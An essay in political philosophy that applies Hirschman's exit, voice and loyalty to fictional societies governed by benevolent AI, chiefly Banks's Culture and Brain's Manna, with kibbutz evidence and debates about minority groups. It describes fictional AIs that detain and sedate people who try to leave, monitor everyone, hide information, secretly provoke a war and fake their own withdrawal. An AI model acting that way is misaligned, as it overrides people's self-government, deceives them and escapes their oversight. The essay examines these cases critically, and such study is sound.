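# Exit and refusal as safeguards in fictional societies run by benevolent AI

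## Benevolent AI rule, self-government, and Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty

Science fiction has long imagined societies that well-meaning artificial intelligences govern competently. The best known is probably the Culture, the galactic civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where machine intelligences called Minds provide trillions of people with everything they need. In an older and grimmer example by Jack Williamson, robots called humanoids are ordered to guard people from harm and end up forbidding them almost everything. An important political difference between these societies is whether people who dislike the arrangement can get out of it. People can leave the Culture, alone or in groups, and those who stay can decline the Minds' attention, while the humanoids allow neither. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this difference comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit,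 Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a short book about failing firms, organisations and states.

The option to leave comes up when readers argue about whether such a society is a despotism. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the Mind of a ship or an artificial world "controls its every function and monitors every inhabitant to ensure contentment", though citizens can tell it to stop listening. The forum essay *the culture novels as a dystopia* concludes that the humans are closer to pets than to independent agents, and one commenter who agrees compares them to a beloved family dog with excellent health care. Another commenter defends the Culture by pointing to the people it lets go their own way, such as the Elench, a faction that split off.

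The defence has some force, since most people would think better of the humanoids if they left even one planet alone. But the complaint about pets was mainly that the humans decide nothing of consequence, and the freedom to leave does not obviously give them a say. The value of that freedom depends on what AI rule takes away and how far leaving can remedy it.

### Rule and advice

Benevolent AI rule means a political order in which AI systems that care about people's good have the final say over common affairs, whatever the formal institutions. An AI can rule a country whose parliament still meets every week, and people can govern themselves even if an AI drafts every law, as long as they keep the final say.

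Suppose an island has an elected assembly of sixty members and an AI that drafts its budget, building code and health rules. Over ten years, the assembly has adopted all nine hundred of the AI's proposals unchanged. Whether the assembly or the AI rules the island depends on whose decision would stand if they disagreed. The members read and debate the drafts, employ staff who could write a rival version, and vote yes because the AI's drafts keep turning out better. If a no vote would mean going without that law, the island is a democracy with a very good adviser. But if the ports, clinics and power grid take instructions directly from the AI and would carry out its plan even after a no vote, the assembly's role is ceremonial. The voting record would be the same in both cases because the assembly has never voted no.

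In an intermediate case, a no vote would stand, but the members can no longer tell a good proposal from a bad one. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses a real and much milder example. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit further crimes, to inform a sentence but not to determine it, on condition that they were warned about the program's opacity and limits. Rost argues that this line between advising and deciding holds while the gap in ability is modest, because the judge can still form an independent view of the case. It is much less clear whether the line holds when the adviser is vastly more capable. An assembly that can no longer form such a view keeps its veto but has no grounds for using it. It seems fair to count that as AI rule,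 or very near it, though the border is blurry.

*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) distinguishes being governed by AI from being governed with it. At the end of 2025, AI's role in real governments was still advisory. Brazilian lawmakers had passed a law written entirely by AI, a fifth of state legislative staffers in the United States reported using AI, and an American federal judge had consulted it on the plain meaning of words in a statute. In each case, a person could have rejected what the AI produced.

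### What self-government is not

Self-government means that a group of people controls the rules and decisions that bind them all. It is easy to confuse with several things a kind AI ruler could supply in abundance.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) examines why a sophisticated AI process should not replace voting. Its test case is a government that acts on AI-generated summaries of what the population wants, drawn either from the data people leave behind or from what they write when asked. The paper compares this to Multivac, Isaac Asimov's fictional computer, which in one story works out the result of a national election by questioning a single voter. Such a government might be more responsive to public wishes than any parliament. The paper objects that delegating decisions to an AI would not guarantee what the philosopher Philip Pettit says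 the democratic state requires, "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share". People whose wishes a machine reads accurately influence the outcome, but they do not control it.

Personal freedom is different from self-government. Isaiah Berlin pointed out in 1958 that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of personal freedom. A citizen of the Culture can live almost anywhere and change bodies more or less at will, which is far more freedom than any actual democracy offers, but it doesn't include a share in deciding what the Culture does. Conversely, a village that votes itself strict rules about noise, drink and dress governs itself but leaves its members little personal freedom. The option to leave looks at first like one more personal freedom, so it takes a further argument to show that it gives a group any control.

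Another argument for AI rule is that it would provide better government. One reader in the discussion of *the culture novels as a dystopia* grants that rule by Minds disempowers humanity but prefers it anyway, arguing that if a life depended on a game against Garry Kasparov, it would be better to let the chess program Stockfish pick the moves. This is a good argument for taking advice, but chess players agree beforehand on what winning is, while much of politics consists in deciding that. Rost uses a more general reply against government by superintelligence, the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", which is the mistake of inferring from someone's superior knowledge that they have the right to give orders. Better decisions may be a reason to listen to whoever makes them, but the right to impose them needs a separate justification.

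Arguments about rule by the wise have usually stopped at the rulers' shortcomings. Robert Dahl, the political scientist whose critique of "guardianship" Rost considers the most sustained modern one, argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any actual group has shown. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, and the kinder novels give it the virtue as well. If the ruler is neither incompetent nor corrupt, anything that still seems wrong with the arrangement must be due to someone else making the decisions.

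### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman wrote about more ordinary institutions. His book starts from the premise that every firm, organisation and state sometimes lapses from efficient or decent behaviour, that many of these lapses can be repaired, and that a society needs forces that push those that lapse back towards doing their job. He wanted to know where those forces come from when quality declines and the customers or members notice.

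People who are dissatisfied with an institution can respond with exit or voice. Exit means leaving, alone or as a group, as when a customer buys another brand, a member resigns or a citizen emigrates. Voice means trying to change the institution from within, by complaint, argument, protest or vote. Exit is usually quiet and all-or-nothing, and management can learn from it that something is wrong, but not what. Voice can range from grumbling to riot. It gives management more information, but it takes effort and generally requires people to act together.

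Customers also have to leave at the right rate for exit to lead a firm to improve. If they all leave in the first bad month, the firm fails before it can fix the problem, and if nobody leaves, it has no reason to try. Hirschman thought the best clientele was a mixture, with enough alert customers to warn the firm by leaving and enough inert ones to keep it in business while it responds.

Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that makes members slower to leave and sometimes readier to speak up. A loyal member may be furious with the institution but stay in the hope of putting things right. For a while, the institution therefore keeps the people who care most about quality and would otherwise leave first.

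Loyalty drew the most criticism. In a 1974 review, Brian Barry called it an "ad hoc equation-filler" that Hirschman could invoke to explain almost any outcome. Barry also objected to treating exit and voice as alternatives, because a person decides separately whether to leave and whether to speak, and can do both or neither. This correction is useful because people who stay silent in a comfortable society may be loyal, resigned, or just busy with other things.

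Stories about AI rulers also contain a response that Hirschman's scheme does not name, which is refusal. Someone who refuses stays in the society and keeps their neighbours but declines the AI's advice or services, as when a Culture citizen tells the Mind to go away. Departures by whole groups fit the scheme better, though with some stretching. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) notes that a group can detach itself from a larger one while staying in the same area, which modern politics calls secession rather than emigration. Hirschman allowed that the concept of exit could cover secession, but confined himself to cases where people physically move away. That restriction makes little sense in a civilisation of ships and artificial worlds, where dissenters can take their territory with them. Secession therefore counts as exit by a group that takes territory, habitats or institutions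 along and rules itself afterwards.

### The Nigerian railway

The idea for the book came from a puzzle Hirschman encountered while studying development projects in the 1960s. The Nigerian railway was performing badly. It was losing traffic to lorries even for cargo that a railway should easily win, such as groundnuts, which were bulky and had to travel some eight hundred miles from the north of the country to the ports. According to textbook economics, competition should have made the railway improve, but after years of competition it had not.

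Hirschman's explanation is that shippers who were unhappy with the trains switched to lorries, which were a decent substitute. The railway lost revenue, but this did not hurt its managers much because it was a public enterprise and they could count on the treasury to cover the deficit. A public outcry might have hurt them, but the shippers best placed to raise one, those with the most at stake and the least patience, had already left. Those who stayed complained less, so the railway could go on providing bad service more or less indefinitely.

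Hirschman reached the counterintuitive conclusion that the railway might have served its customers better as a monopoly, because customers with nowhere else to go would "raise hell". He had no similar railway without lorries to compare it with, so this one case shows how the mechanism could work but does not prove that it was the main cause. The argument also depends on how the railway was funded and which customers left first. A private company living off its fares would have felt the departures, and if the meekest shippers had left first, the angry ones would have stayed to complain.

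### Two disciplines and four claims

Hirschman thought that economists and political scientists had each concentrated on one of exit and voice and neglected the other. Economists trusted exit. His favourite example was Milton Friedman, who proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their views directly, by moving their children to another school, instead of struggling through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman remarked that someone with less training in economics might suppose that the direct way to express a view is to express it. Political scientists studied voice and tended to assume that people who did not protest had acquiesced. In a later restatement, Hirschman wrote that they had neglected the part exit might play in political behaviour.

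Hirschman wanted both exit and voice, and knew that they interfere with each other. Exit can weaken voice, as it did on the railway, but it can also strengthen it. Thierer (2020), in *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*, a libertarian essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, relies on Hirschman's remark that complaints are more effective when everyone concerned understands that the complainers could leave. The two effects are more compatible than they first seem, because the possibility of leaving lends weight to a complaint as long as the complainer is still there to make it. Later scholars, some using formal models, have disagreed about which effect is usually stronger.

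Hirschman's scheme begins with an institution that has stopped doing its job. An AI ruler like the Minds in the novels may never decline in this way, and a citizen who objects to it may have no lapse to point to, only a wish that people should decide for themselves. So the reasons for valuing exit from a failing firm do not automatically apply to AI rule. Writers who favour exit also tend to offer several reasons at once. Thierer, for example, moves from exit as a check on officials to exit as a way of teaching them what "consent of the governed" means, which is a separate idea.

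Four claims might connect a right to leave with self-government under a benevolent AI. The discipline claim is that the threat of departures keeps the ruler responsive. The consent claim is that people who stay when they could leave have agreed to be ruled. The non-domination claim is that people who can leave are not at the ruler's mercy, however much power it has over those inside. The refuge claim is that a right to leave preserves self-government for those who leave, because they can run their own affairs elsewhere.

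## What makes an option to leave real

All four claims assume that people under AI rule can leave, but "leaving" can mean different things. Suppose a teacher dislikes how the AI that governs her town runs the schools. She can ignore its lesson plans and use her own, which is refusal. She can move to another town where the same AI governs but the schools are different. She can emigrate to a country where the AI has no authority. Or she and her neighbours can declare the town independent and keep the school, the houses and the reservoir, which is secession.

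Refusal, moving between towns, emigration and secession differ in who has the final say afterwards. If someone refuses or moves between towns, the AI still decides how much refusal to tolerate and what kinds of town exist. If she emigrates, she leaves the AI's authority and comes under that of whoever governs her new home, which may be a king or another AI. Only secession by itself gives a group the chance to control its common affairs.

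Moving between communities is easy to overrate. Parents who use one of Friedman's school vouchers can leave a school, but they still deal with the government that issues the vouchers. Likewise, the teacher can leave a town and remain in the political order it belongs to. A better town may be all she wants, but having many towns to choose from would not show that anyone could live without the ruler.

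### The debate about minority groups

The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Subjects who could not accept their prince's choice had a right to emigrate, but they first had to pay off their debts to him, which could be impossible. Brian Barry saw a similar gap in modern arguments about religious and ethnic minorities. He observes that people who would let such groups run themselves often stress the right of exit, but tend not to insist that members must be able to use it (*Culture and Equality*, 2001; reprinted in part in Matravers and Pike, *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*, 2003).

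The political theorist Chandran Kukathas comes close to saying that the bare right to leave is enough. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a collection of communities that tolerate one another, though many may be illiberal internally. On his view, members can demand that nobody force them to stay, but not that the group treat them equally or make leaving easy. They may lose nearly everything they have by leaving, but Kukathas still regards the choice as free. He has a serious reason for requiring so little. A government that may intervene wherever leaving is hard can intervene almost anywhere, and Kukathas fears a powerful state more than small oppressive groups.

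In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin had replied to his earlier essays. She argued that girls who grow up in a closed group may have the right to leave but be unable to use it, and that the members with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A girl's family may take her out of school before her brothers, arrange an early marriage for her, and teach her from infancy that a good woman obeys. By the time she is old enough to leave, she may have small children, no way to earn a living, and little idea of how else she might live.

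Halley argues in *Culture Constrains* that a culture reaches children before they can judge it, and that some parents withdraw their children from school to keep them from being tempted by the outside world. The US Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, at about fourteen.

Barry argues that people don't lose an option just because their beliefs stop them from taking it. He was responding to the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, who held that something is an opportunity only for a person with the cultural disposition to use it. Barry's counterexample is a member of a sect that forbids every book except the Bible. If this person can read and has access to a public library, Barry says, they have the same opportunity to read widely as anyone else and choose not to take it. He seems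 right about the adult, since otherwise a contented monk would count as a prisoner. But he assumes that the member can read, so a child whom the sect never taught to read would lack the opportunity even on his account. It is harder to say whether someone has the opportunity if they can read but their upbringing was designed to stop them from ever wanting to read widely.

Barry also sorted the costs of leaving by where they come from. Someone who leaves the Catholic Church can no longer take communion there. This is an intrinsic cost, because the loss is part of what leaving means. If old friends from the parish stop inviting them to dinner, the cost is associative. It may hurt the most, but the friends are free to choose their company, and no decent government could order them to be friendly. If a Catholic garage owner fires them for leaving, the cost is external, and the law can forbid the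 firing. Barry lets groups expel members who break their rules, however unequal the rules are, but does not let them impose what he calls "gratuitous losses" on people who leave.

### Six questions

Kukathas, Okin and Barry disagree about how much a right of exit has to include. Between them, though, they cover most of what one would want to know about a society whose defenders say that people can leave it:

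1. Is there somewhere to go that will admit you? An unlocked door is of little use if it opens onto a desert, or onto countries that turn everyone back.
2. What do you lose? The answer should cover relationships, safety and knowledge as well as goods, and separate the losses that are part of leaving from those that someone adds.
3. Can you know what life outside is like? It matters who supplies the information, since a ruler that wants to keep people can describe the outside as it pleases.
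4. Can you want to leave? Contentment is no evidence against a society, unless the ruler has arranged matters so that nobody can become discontented.
5. Can you return? If so, you can try life outside for a year and see. If not, you have to stake everything on what you knew beforehand.
6. Who is the guarantor? The right matters most when the ruler would rather you stayed, so someone else may have to enforce it.

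The answers can't be added up into a score. If nobody will admit you, it hardly matters that leaving is free of charge. But the cost of leaving is a matter of degree, and there is no obvious point at which leaving becomes too expensive to be a real option. Being able to return is desirable but perhaps not essential, since emigrants have often knowingly left for good.

In the debate about minorities, a larger state surrounds the group, so it seems easy to say who can guarantee the right to leave. Police can escort a woman out of a sect's compound into a society with courts, shelters and jobs. Even Kukathas, who wants the state to interfere very little, relies on a wider society that will take leavers in. According to the abstract of his later essay *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), the right depends partly on the society that the leaver enters and the leaver's own status. Zucker (2022), in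 *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have nevertheless failed to account for the state's part in making members vulnerable in the first place. Under an AI that governs everything within reach, there may be no larger state, and it becomes hard to say whether the ruler itself can guarantee that right.

### Who left the kibbutz

The question about losses has the best evidence. Israeli kibbutzim were communes that pooled everything their members earned and shared it equally. They provided meals, medical care, schooling and old-age support, and members did not own even their homes. Members could leave at any time, but if they did, they had no claim on the common property. In 1995, about 120,000 people lived in 268 of these communities.

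The economist Ran Abramitzky studied who left kibbutzim and what kept others from leaving. To study individuals, he used a representative 4% sample of Israelis whose 1983 and 1995 census answers had been linked by the national statistics bureau. To study whole communities, he assembled data for *The Limits of Equality* (2007) on the wealth, size, age structure and voting record of 184 kibbutzim, about 70% of the total.

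More than a fifth of kibbutz members left between the two censuses. Having at least a high-school education raised the exit rate by 9.8 percentage points. People in highly skilled occupations were over 8 points more likely to leave, and those in low-skilled ones over 9 points less likely. An engineer and a dishwasher received equal shares inside the kibbutz but very different wages in the city, so this pattern would be expected if money mattered. According to *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, Abramitzky's study of the individual data, the pattern also held for ability that a census does not record, since even leavers with little schooling did well in the city labour market. People who moved into a kibbutz had earned less beforehand than comparable people who stayed out.

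Abramitzky explains the role of common property with a simple model. Suppose half the members could earn 100 outside and half could earn 40, so the average is 70. If the common property is worth 20 per member, equal sharing gives everyone 90, and the high earners do better by leaving. If it is worth 30, everyone gets 100, which is just enough to keep the high earners. In general, nobody gains by leaving once the property per head is worth at least half the gap between high and low earnings. The result depends on leavers forfeiting their share. As Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, people who leave keep their brain, but "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". If the high earners could take their 30 with them, they would have 130 outside and would leave.

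A financial crisis gave him a way to test this. In the years before 1985, kibbutzim had borrowed heavily to enlarge flats and improve dining halls and pools. The government's anti-inflation programme then left some with crushing debts and others with manageable ones, depending largely on when they had taken out their loans. A new regulation also ended the kibbutzim's arrangement to cover one another's debts. Kibbutzim that had had much the same standard of living suddenly differed in wealth, mostly through luck.

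Members of richer kibbutzim were less likely to leave. A one-point higher kibbutz credit rating was associated with an exit rate 0.57 percentage points lower, after controlling for size, age and other characteristics. Abramitzky's main measure of ideology in this analysis was support for socialist parties, which made no detectable difference to exit, although more ideological kibbutzim kept equal sharing longer. Most people who left were between twenty and forty, and very few left after forty-five.

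The evidence has gaps. The census sample omitted the names of members' kibbutzim to protect confidentiality, so Abramitzky could not check whether wealth kept the most skilled members in particular from leaving. A review of his later book, *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, also warns against generalising from the years between the censuses to a longer period. Some members of rich kibbutzim may also have stayed because life there was more pleasant, and the model cannot distinguish them from members who would have left if they could have taken a fair share of the assets.

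Still, the kibbutz shows how an institution can make leaving hard without punishing anyone, simply by owning everything and sharing it generously. A benevolent AI that provides homes, medicine and company would do the same on a much larger scale. A good education helped people who left the kibbutz, but if machines do all the useful work, it may not earn the AI's citizens a living outside.

It is a separate question whether people who leave have a right to some of the property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), former members of a Hutterite colony, which also held its goods in common, sued for a share of the assets after the colony had expelled them. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim. Barry's rule against gratuitous losses doesn't obviously settle such a case, because a commune can reply that it needs the property to look after those who stay. That reply would be much weaker from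 an AI that could build each leaver a house, or a spaceship, and leave everyone else almost no worse off.

### From terrafoam to Australia

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) is a useful first case because its narrator, Jacob, moves from one automated society to another. In its future United States, robots and a management program called Manna have taken most jobs, and the government puts people who cannot support themselves in huge windowless dormitories made of a cheap material called terrafoam. The robots there serve acceptable food and are always polite. A wealthy elite owns the machines and mainly wants the unemployed out of sight, so this is not quite benevolent AI rule. But the machines that residents deal with every day look after them and won't let them leave.

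The dormitories have no walls around them. When Jacob walks too far, robots tell him to turn back for his own safety, citing construction, flooding or, once, a rabid dog. If he keeps going, they inject him and he wakes up in his room. Residents are formally allowed to leave once they have a means of support, but Manna controls the jobs. Like the girl in Okin's argument, Jacob has a right he can't use, but the obstacle is the system's control over the condition for leaving rather than his upbringing.

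After a year, two women arrive from the Australia Project, a society in which robots produce everything and each resident receives an equal income in credits. Jacob can go because his father bought two $1,000 shares in the corporation behind it. One share admits Jacob, and he gives the other to his roommate Burt, who has been in terrafoam for ten years. Their neighbour Mike gets no offer. Two people on the same corridor can therefore differ in whether anywhere will admit them.

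People in Terrafoam also know too little about the outside. Jacob has never heard of the Australia Project, though it takes in some 400,000 people a day. The women who visit him have to bring a catalogue on a paper-like material because the robots allow nothing metal or electronic into the building. Jacob wants to leave and has almost nothing to lose, but nobody guarantees that he can. The women explain that the robots would stop him from walking out because he would end up homeless on a city street, where rich people would have to look at him. The robots let him board a plane because he will be in another country and there will be one less person to feed. If the owners had preferred to keep him, he would have had nobody to appeal to.

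In *Manna*, Jacob and Burt must sign nine principles before they go, one of which is "Obey the rules". They then face six weeks of orientation, which newcomers who fit in badly repeat. Dudek, in a Polish article on the right of exit, considers whether such a right might work as an instrument of assimilation. Jacob's case is an example, because he can leave terrafoam only on condition that he becomes a suitable resident of somewhere else.

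The Australia Project is far kinder, so it is easy to overlook whether its residents can leave. They travel all over the world and can find out how other people live. But Brain shows nobody leaving for good, and doesn't say what would happen to someone who did, or whether they could come back. They would presumably take very little with them, because nobody there owns anything and goods return to the common stock. The society also treats most crime as a misunderstanding of its rules, to be cured by re-education. It might treat a wish to leave the same way, though Brain never raises the case.

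Jacob finds two milder ways of withdrawing. He moves to a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where people grow their own food and build their own houses. He also refuses most of the services on offer, and for days at a time he hardly uses his Vertebrane, the computer that surgeons have installed in his neck. He is very happy, but he still lives under the same system, and Brain gives no hint that the system stops watching him.

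That system includes robot referees, which monitor what every resident sees and feels. A referee that expects violence can disconnect a person's brain from their muscles and take over the body. Jacob's guide Linda tells him that all the residents take part in making the rules. If so, they may well have voted for a right to leave. But the robots are the only enforcers Brain describes, and the residents' main protection against them is the robots' own strict moral code. The referees could therefore physically stop a resident from leaving, even if the rules allowed it.

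## The Culture: seceding factions, individual leavers and refusers

Brain never shows whether anyone can leave the Australia Project for good. Iain M. Banks says much more about leaving the Culture, which he described in nine novels and a few shorter works between 1987 and 2012. How well a departure goes depends a good deal on whether a Mind leaves too.

In his 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks puts the Culture's population at thirty trillion, spread thinly across the galaxy. Most live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds about three million kilometres across, each run by an AI at its hub. Many others live on starships, the largest of which carry millions of people. Every starship has a Mind, which is to the ship roughly what a brain is to a body. Drones, robots about as intelligent as humans, are also citizens. A section called Contact deals with other civilisations, and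 its secret service, Special Circumstances, carries out the morally questionable operations. Machines make whatever people want, so there is no money, and people rely on manners instead of laws.

### Voting in the Culture

On paper, citizens have plenty of voice. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every human and machine has one vote. If an issue concerns only part of a habitat, anyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote. A machine then usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Banks describes the levers of power as "extremely widely distributed, and very short".

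Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, retells a dispute from *Look to Windward* (2000). A man on Masaq' Orbital wants to run cable cars across a wilderness. The Hub, the Mind in charge, refuses to build them because it designed the area to stay wild, but it gives him the manufacturing capacity to do it himself. When opponents start undoing his work, the residents hold a long series of votes, including votes on who may vote. In the end he may finish the line if he promises not to build another elsewhere. The plan went ahead even though the Hub disliked it, so the residents seem to have had the final say on this matter.

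Cases like this with more at stake are harder to find. On a starship there is less that people can sensibly vote on, though Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. Each Mind has one vote, like anyone else, but Minds know far more than other voters, who depend on what the Minds choose to share. Norman quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* (1988) in which the Culture has, in theory, total freedom of information, except that the contents of a Mind are as private as a human's thoughts. In that novel, Special Circumstances hides the existence of an empire from most citizens. In *Excession* (1996), several Minds secretly lure a sadistic species called the Affront into starting a war, and no citizen gets to vote on the plan.

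### Why Banks thought secession would be easy

The Culture began as a secession about nine thousand years before the stories, when ships and habitats from seven or eight humanoid species allied to stay independent of the states and companies they had grown out of. Banks thought life in space would favour such rebels. A government on a planet can surround a rebellious province and starve it out, but a ship or habitat must be almost self-sufficient to survive in space, so a siege does it little harm, and it may be able to fly away.

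The government could still destroy the rebels' ship, since a vacuum surrounds it and everyone aboard relies on complicated machinery to breathe. But it would lose whatever it had hoped to gain by keeping the ship. Destroying a few ships to frighten the others also tends to backfire. Banks reckons that if all but the most repressive regimes kill a hundred rebels, they will face two or three hundred by the end of the day. The government also has to win every time, because the rebels can keep trying until they succeed once.

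Banks concedes that this struggle is where it is easiest to imagine the Culture's history going differently. His argument assumes that a government can stop a ship only by wrecking it, but advanced warships in the novels carry "effectors", which can take control of another machine's computers from a great distance. A ruler could use them to bring a runaway habitat back intact. Banks was also thinking of governments and companies that need their subjects' labour and taxes. The Minds need neither, so they have less reason to stop anyone leaving. Secession from the mature Culture may be easy mainly because nobody tries to prevent it.

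By then, a ship that secedes gives up almost nothing, unlike a member leaving a kibbutz. The largest ships, General Systems Vehicles, carry all the Culture's knowledge and can make anything the Culture makes. According to a passage in *Surface Detail* (2010) that Norman cites, any one of them could rebuild the entire Culture from scratch.

The people on board a Culture starship depend on it, but Banks writes that the ships don't need humans to run them and gives the humans a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". They can secede if their ship's Mind agrees, or if they find another that does. If the Mind wants to secede or withdraw and they don't, they have to move off the ship. The *Sleeper Service*, a General Systems Vehicle in *Excession*, has turned "Eccentric", the Culture's word for a Mind that withdraws from normal duties. It was built to carry millions, but when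 the story begins it has one waking human passenger.

### The Peace Faction

The largest secession was over a war with the Idirans, a religious empire that was conquering its neighbours but did not immediately threaten the Culture. Just before the war began, the Culture's ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The majority voted for war, and the minority declared itself neutral and became the Peace Faction. The war lasted forty-eight years and, by the count appended to *Consider Phlebas* (1987), killed more than 850 billion sentient beings. Afterwards, many in the Peace Faction refused to rejoin unless the Culture permanently renounced force, which it never did. Banks mentions millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems that stayed outside the Culture.

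Secession spared the pacifists from taking part in the killing, and because their worlds seceded with them, most kept their homes, neighbours and technology. But it did not stop the war, and staying away afterwards did not persuade the majority to give up force. Their departure may even have made the majority slightly more warlike, because the people most opposed to war no longer voted in its ballots, much as Hirschman's railway lost its angriest customers. Banks doesn't say that secession had this effect, and the pacifists had already lost the most important vote before they left.

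Because votes were counted ship by ship and habitat by habitat, some people also ended up on the side they had voted against. Suppose an Orbital of fifty billion people voted for war by sixty per cent to forty. The twenty billion who had voted for peace would then live on a belligerent world, and could join the Peace Faction only by moving. Travel is free and easy in the Culture, so they wouldn't be trapped, but they would have to leave behind places and neighbours that pacifists in habitats that voted for peace could keep.

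The Peace Faction no longer had to accept the majority's decisions, which is a real gain in self-government. But it took its Minds along, and Banks gives no sign that humans have a larger part in running it than they had before. Secession works well for someone who objects to the Culture's wars, but it does little for someone who objects to being ruled by Minds, because the ship they leave on is itself a Mind.

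### Factions that wanted to live differently

The Zetetic Elench left the Culture because they disagreed with it about how to treat other civilisations. Contact tries to change the civilisations it meets, usually for the better, whereas the Elench want to be changed by them. This can be dangerous. In *Excession*, the mysterious object of the title takes control of an Elench ship that investigates it.

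The Culture lets people live more or less as they like, so it is not obvious why the Elench had to secede. The likely reason is that foreign policy, unlike diet, is hard to leave to individual choice. A civilisation can't easily run one foreign service that reforms its neighbours and another that imitates them. The Elench could have tried to win a vote and put up with Contact if they lost, but seceding gave them their own policy without having to persuade thirty trillion people.

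Banks says much less about another breakaway group, the AhForgetIt Tendency. To judge by its name, its members had tired of the Culture's efforts to help other civilisations. People in the novels collectively call such groups the Ulterior, meaning factions no longer quite part of the Culture. The boundary is vague, and citizens may describe themselves as eighty per cent Culture. This makes leaving easier, because a group can drift away over centuries without ever making a final break.

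The vagueness also makes it hard to tell who has really left. The *Sleeper Service* appears to have given up on the Culture, and other ships follow it for decades to monitor it. It turns out to be secretly working for Special Circumstances and building a fleet of eighty thousand warships. Nothing suggests that the Elench or the Peace Faction are similar fakes, but a human passenger would have no good way to check.

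### Leaving alone

Banks discusses individual leavers using megalomaniacs as his example. The Culture has a few, and it mostly diverts them into elaborate games. One who wants more can get a starship without an AI and set off to become emperor of some backward planet, but Contact is equally free to follow and do whatever it thinks appropriate to prevent harm.

Others renounce the Culture for a civilisation that offers the kinds of reward they want. They lose access to the Culture's technology, and Contact supervises their arrival to ensure they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. Contact can also interfere later "if it sees fit".

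The case for these conditions is strong when the leaver is a would-be emperor, since one person with Culture weapons could enslave a medieval planet. In Barry's terms, taking away the weapons is not a gratuitous loss, because it protects other people. The case is weaker for someone who wants to settle an empty asteroid with a few friends and live without Minds, since they would threaten nobody and the Culture could easily give them tools and medicine. Banks doesn't discuss such people, but he mentions some old asteroid habitats whose membership of the Culture is doubtful, so perhaps the settlers could live as they wish without formally renouncing anything.

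The best-known individual leaver is Dervley Linter, in the novella "The State of the Art" (1989). He is a crew member on a Contact ship secretly studying Earth in 1977, and he decides to stay because he finds life there more real than life at home. He wants to live as Earth's people do, so the ship removes his bodily enhancements at his request, to the dismay of his friend and colleague Diziet Sma. Muggers later kill him in New York. Norman recounts that Sma calls for help on her terminal, the device that connects citizens to the Minds, but cannot save him.

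Linter gave up his enhancements because he wanted an ordinary human life, with its risks. Contact didn't require him to do so in order to leave, so the terms of exit are not to blame for his death. But his death does show how much safety a citizen of the Culture has to lose, because on an Orbital a machine would almost certainly have stopped the attack or repaired the damage.

The main character of "A Gift from the Culture", a 1987 short story, has also gone to live in another society. Local criminals pressure him into shooting down a spaceship with a Culture gun. They need him because the gun fires only for someone from the Culture. He has lost the Culture's protection, but his body still makes him useful to them. An apparent emigrant from the Culture fares better in *Inversions* (1998), where he makes a career as a bodyguard on a planet with roughly medieval technology.

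Genar-Hofoen, a human diplomat in *Excession*, gets the best terms of all the leavers. He likes the Affront despite their cruelty and wants to live among them. Some Minds need him to visit the *Sleeper Service*, and they reward him with an Affronter's body. Contact and Special Circumstances sometimes employ other misfits. Having something the Minds want helps a human leave the Culture in comfort.

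AIs can be misfits too, because the Culture lets their personalities develop freely and a few turn out badly. Banks writes that such an AI may choose cooperative redesign, a more limited role, or an exile as constrained as that of human leavers. An AI that accepts redesign may be happy to stay afterwards, but only because its designers have removed whatever made it want to leave. In *The Player of Games*, the drone Mawhrin-Skel claims to have taken the limited role, giving up its weapons after Special Circumstances rejected it.

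The terms of exit therefore favour those who leave with ships, rather than machines in general. A seceding fleet keeps its technology, while a lone human or a misfit drone loses most of it and is watched by Contact. This may be because the Culture trusts Minds not to play god on backward planets, but Contact would also find it much harder to impose conditions on a million starships than on Linter.

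Unlike the factions, the individual leaver gets away from the Minds. Once the ship has gone, Linter will live where no AI has the final say. But he will live there as a foreigner with false papers, if he has any, in countries where he has no vote. He will have no political community to join, whereas the Peace Faction remains one, though it still has its Minds.

### Staying and refusing

People who stay can refuse a great deal. Banks writes that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, and many citizens decline immortality, unusual bodies or the company of machines. When citizens tell a Mind to stop listening, it appears to comply, "at least temporarily", as Alan Jacobs puts it in The New Atlantis. His hedge is reasonable, because they cannot check. Norman points out that the Minds can view every part of every habitat, which is how they rescue people from accidents so quickly.

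Murderers in the Culture can't refuse supervision. The Culture offers them treatment and assigns each a slap-drone, a robot that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. Milder versions exist for people who are violent but haven't killed. The drone doesn't lock anyone up, but people with one tend not to be invited to parties. Heath observes in *Why the Culture Wins* that such drones make a criminal justice system, one of the main functions of the state, unnecessary. The Culture also lacks some of that system's safeguards, since Banks describes no trial or appeal.

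In *Surface Detail*, a slap-drone also limits exit. A ship gives a young woman, Lededje, a new body after a rich man on her home planet murders her. She may go home whenever she likes, but because she intends to kill her murderer, the ship will send a slap-drone with her. She avoids this supervision only because the Mind of another ship, a warship with fewer scruples, disagrees and offers her a lift. Most people would probably agree that the first ship had good reason to send the drone, but Lededje isn't a citizen and hasn't done anything yet.

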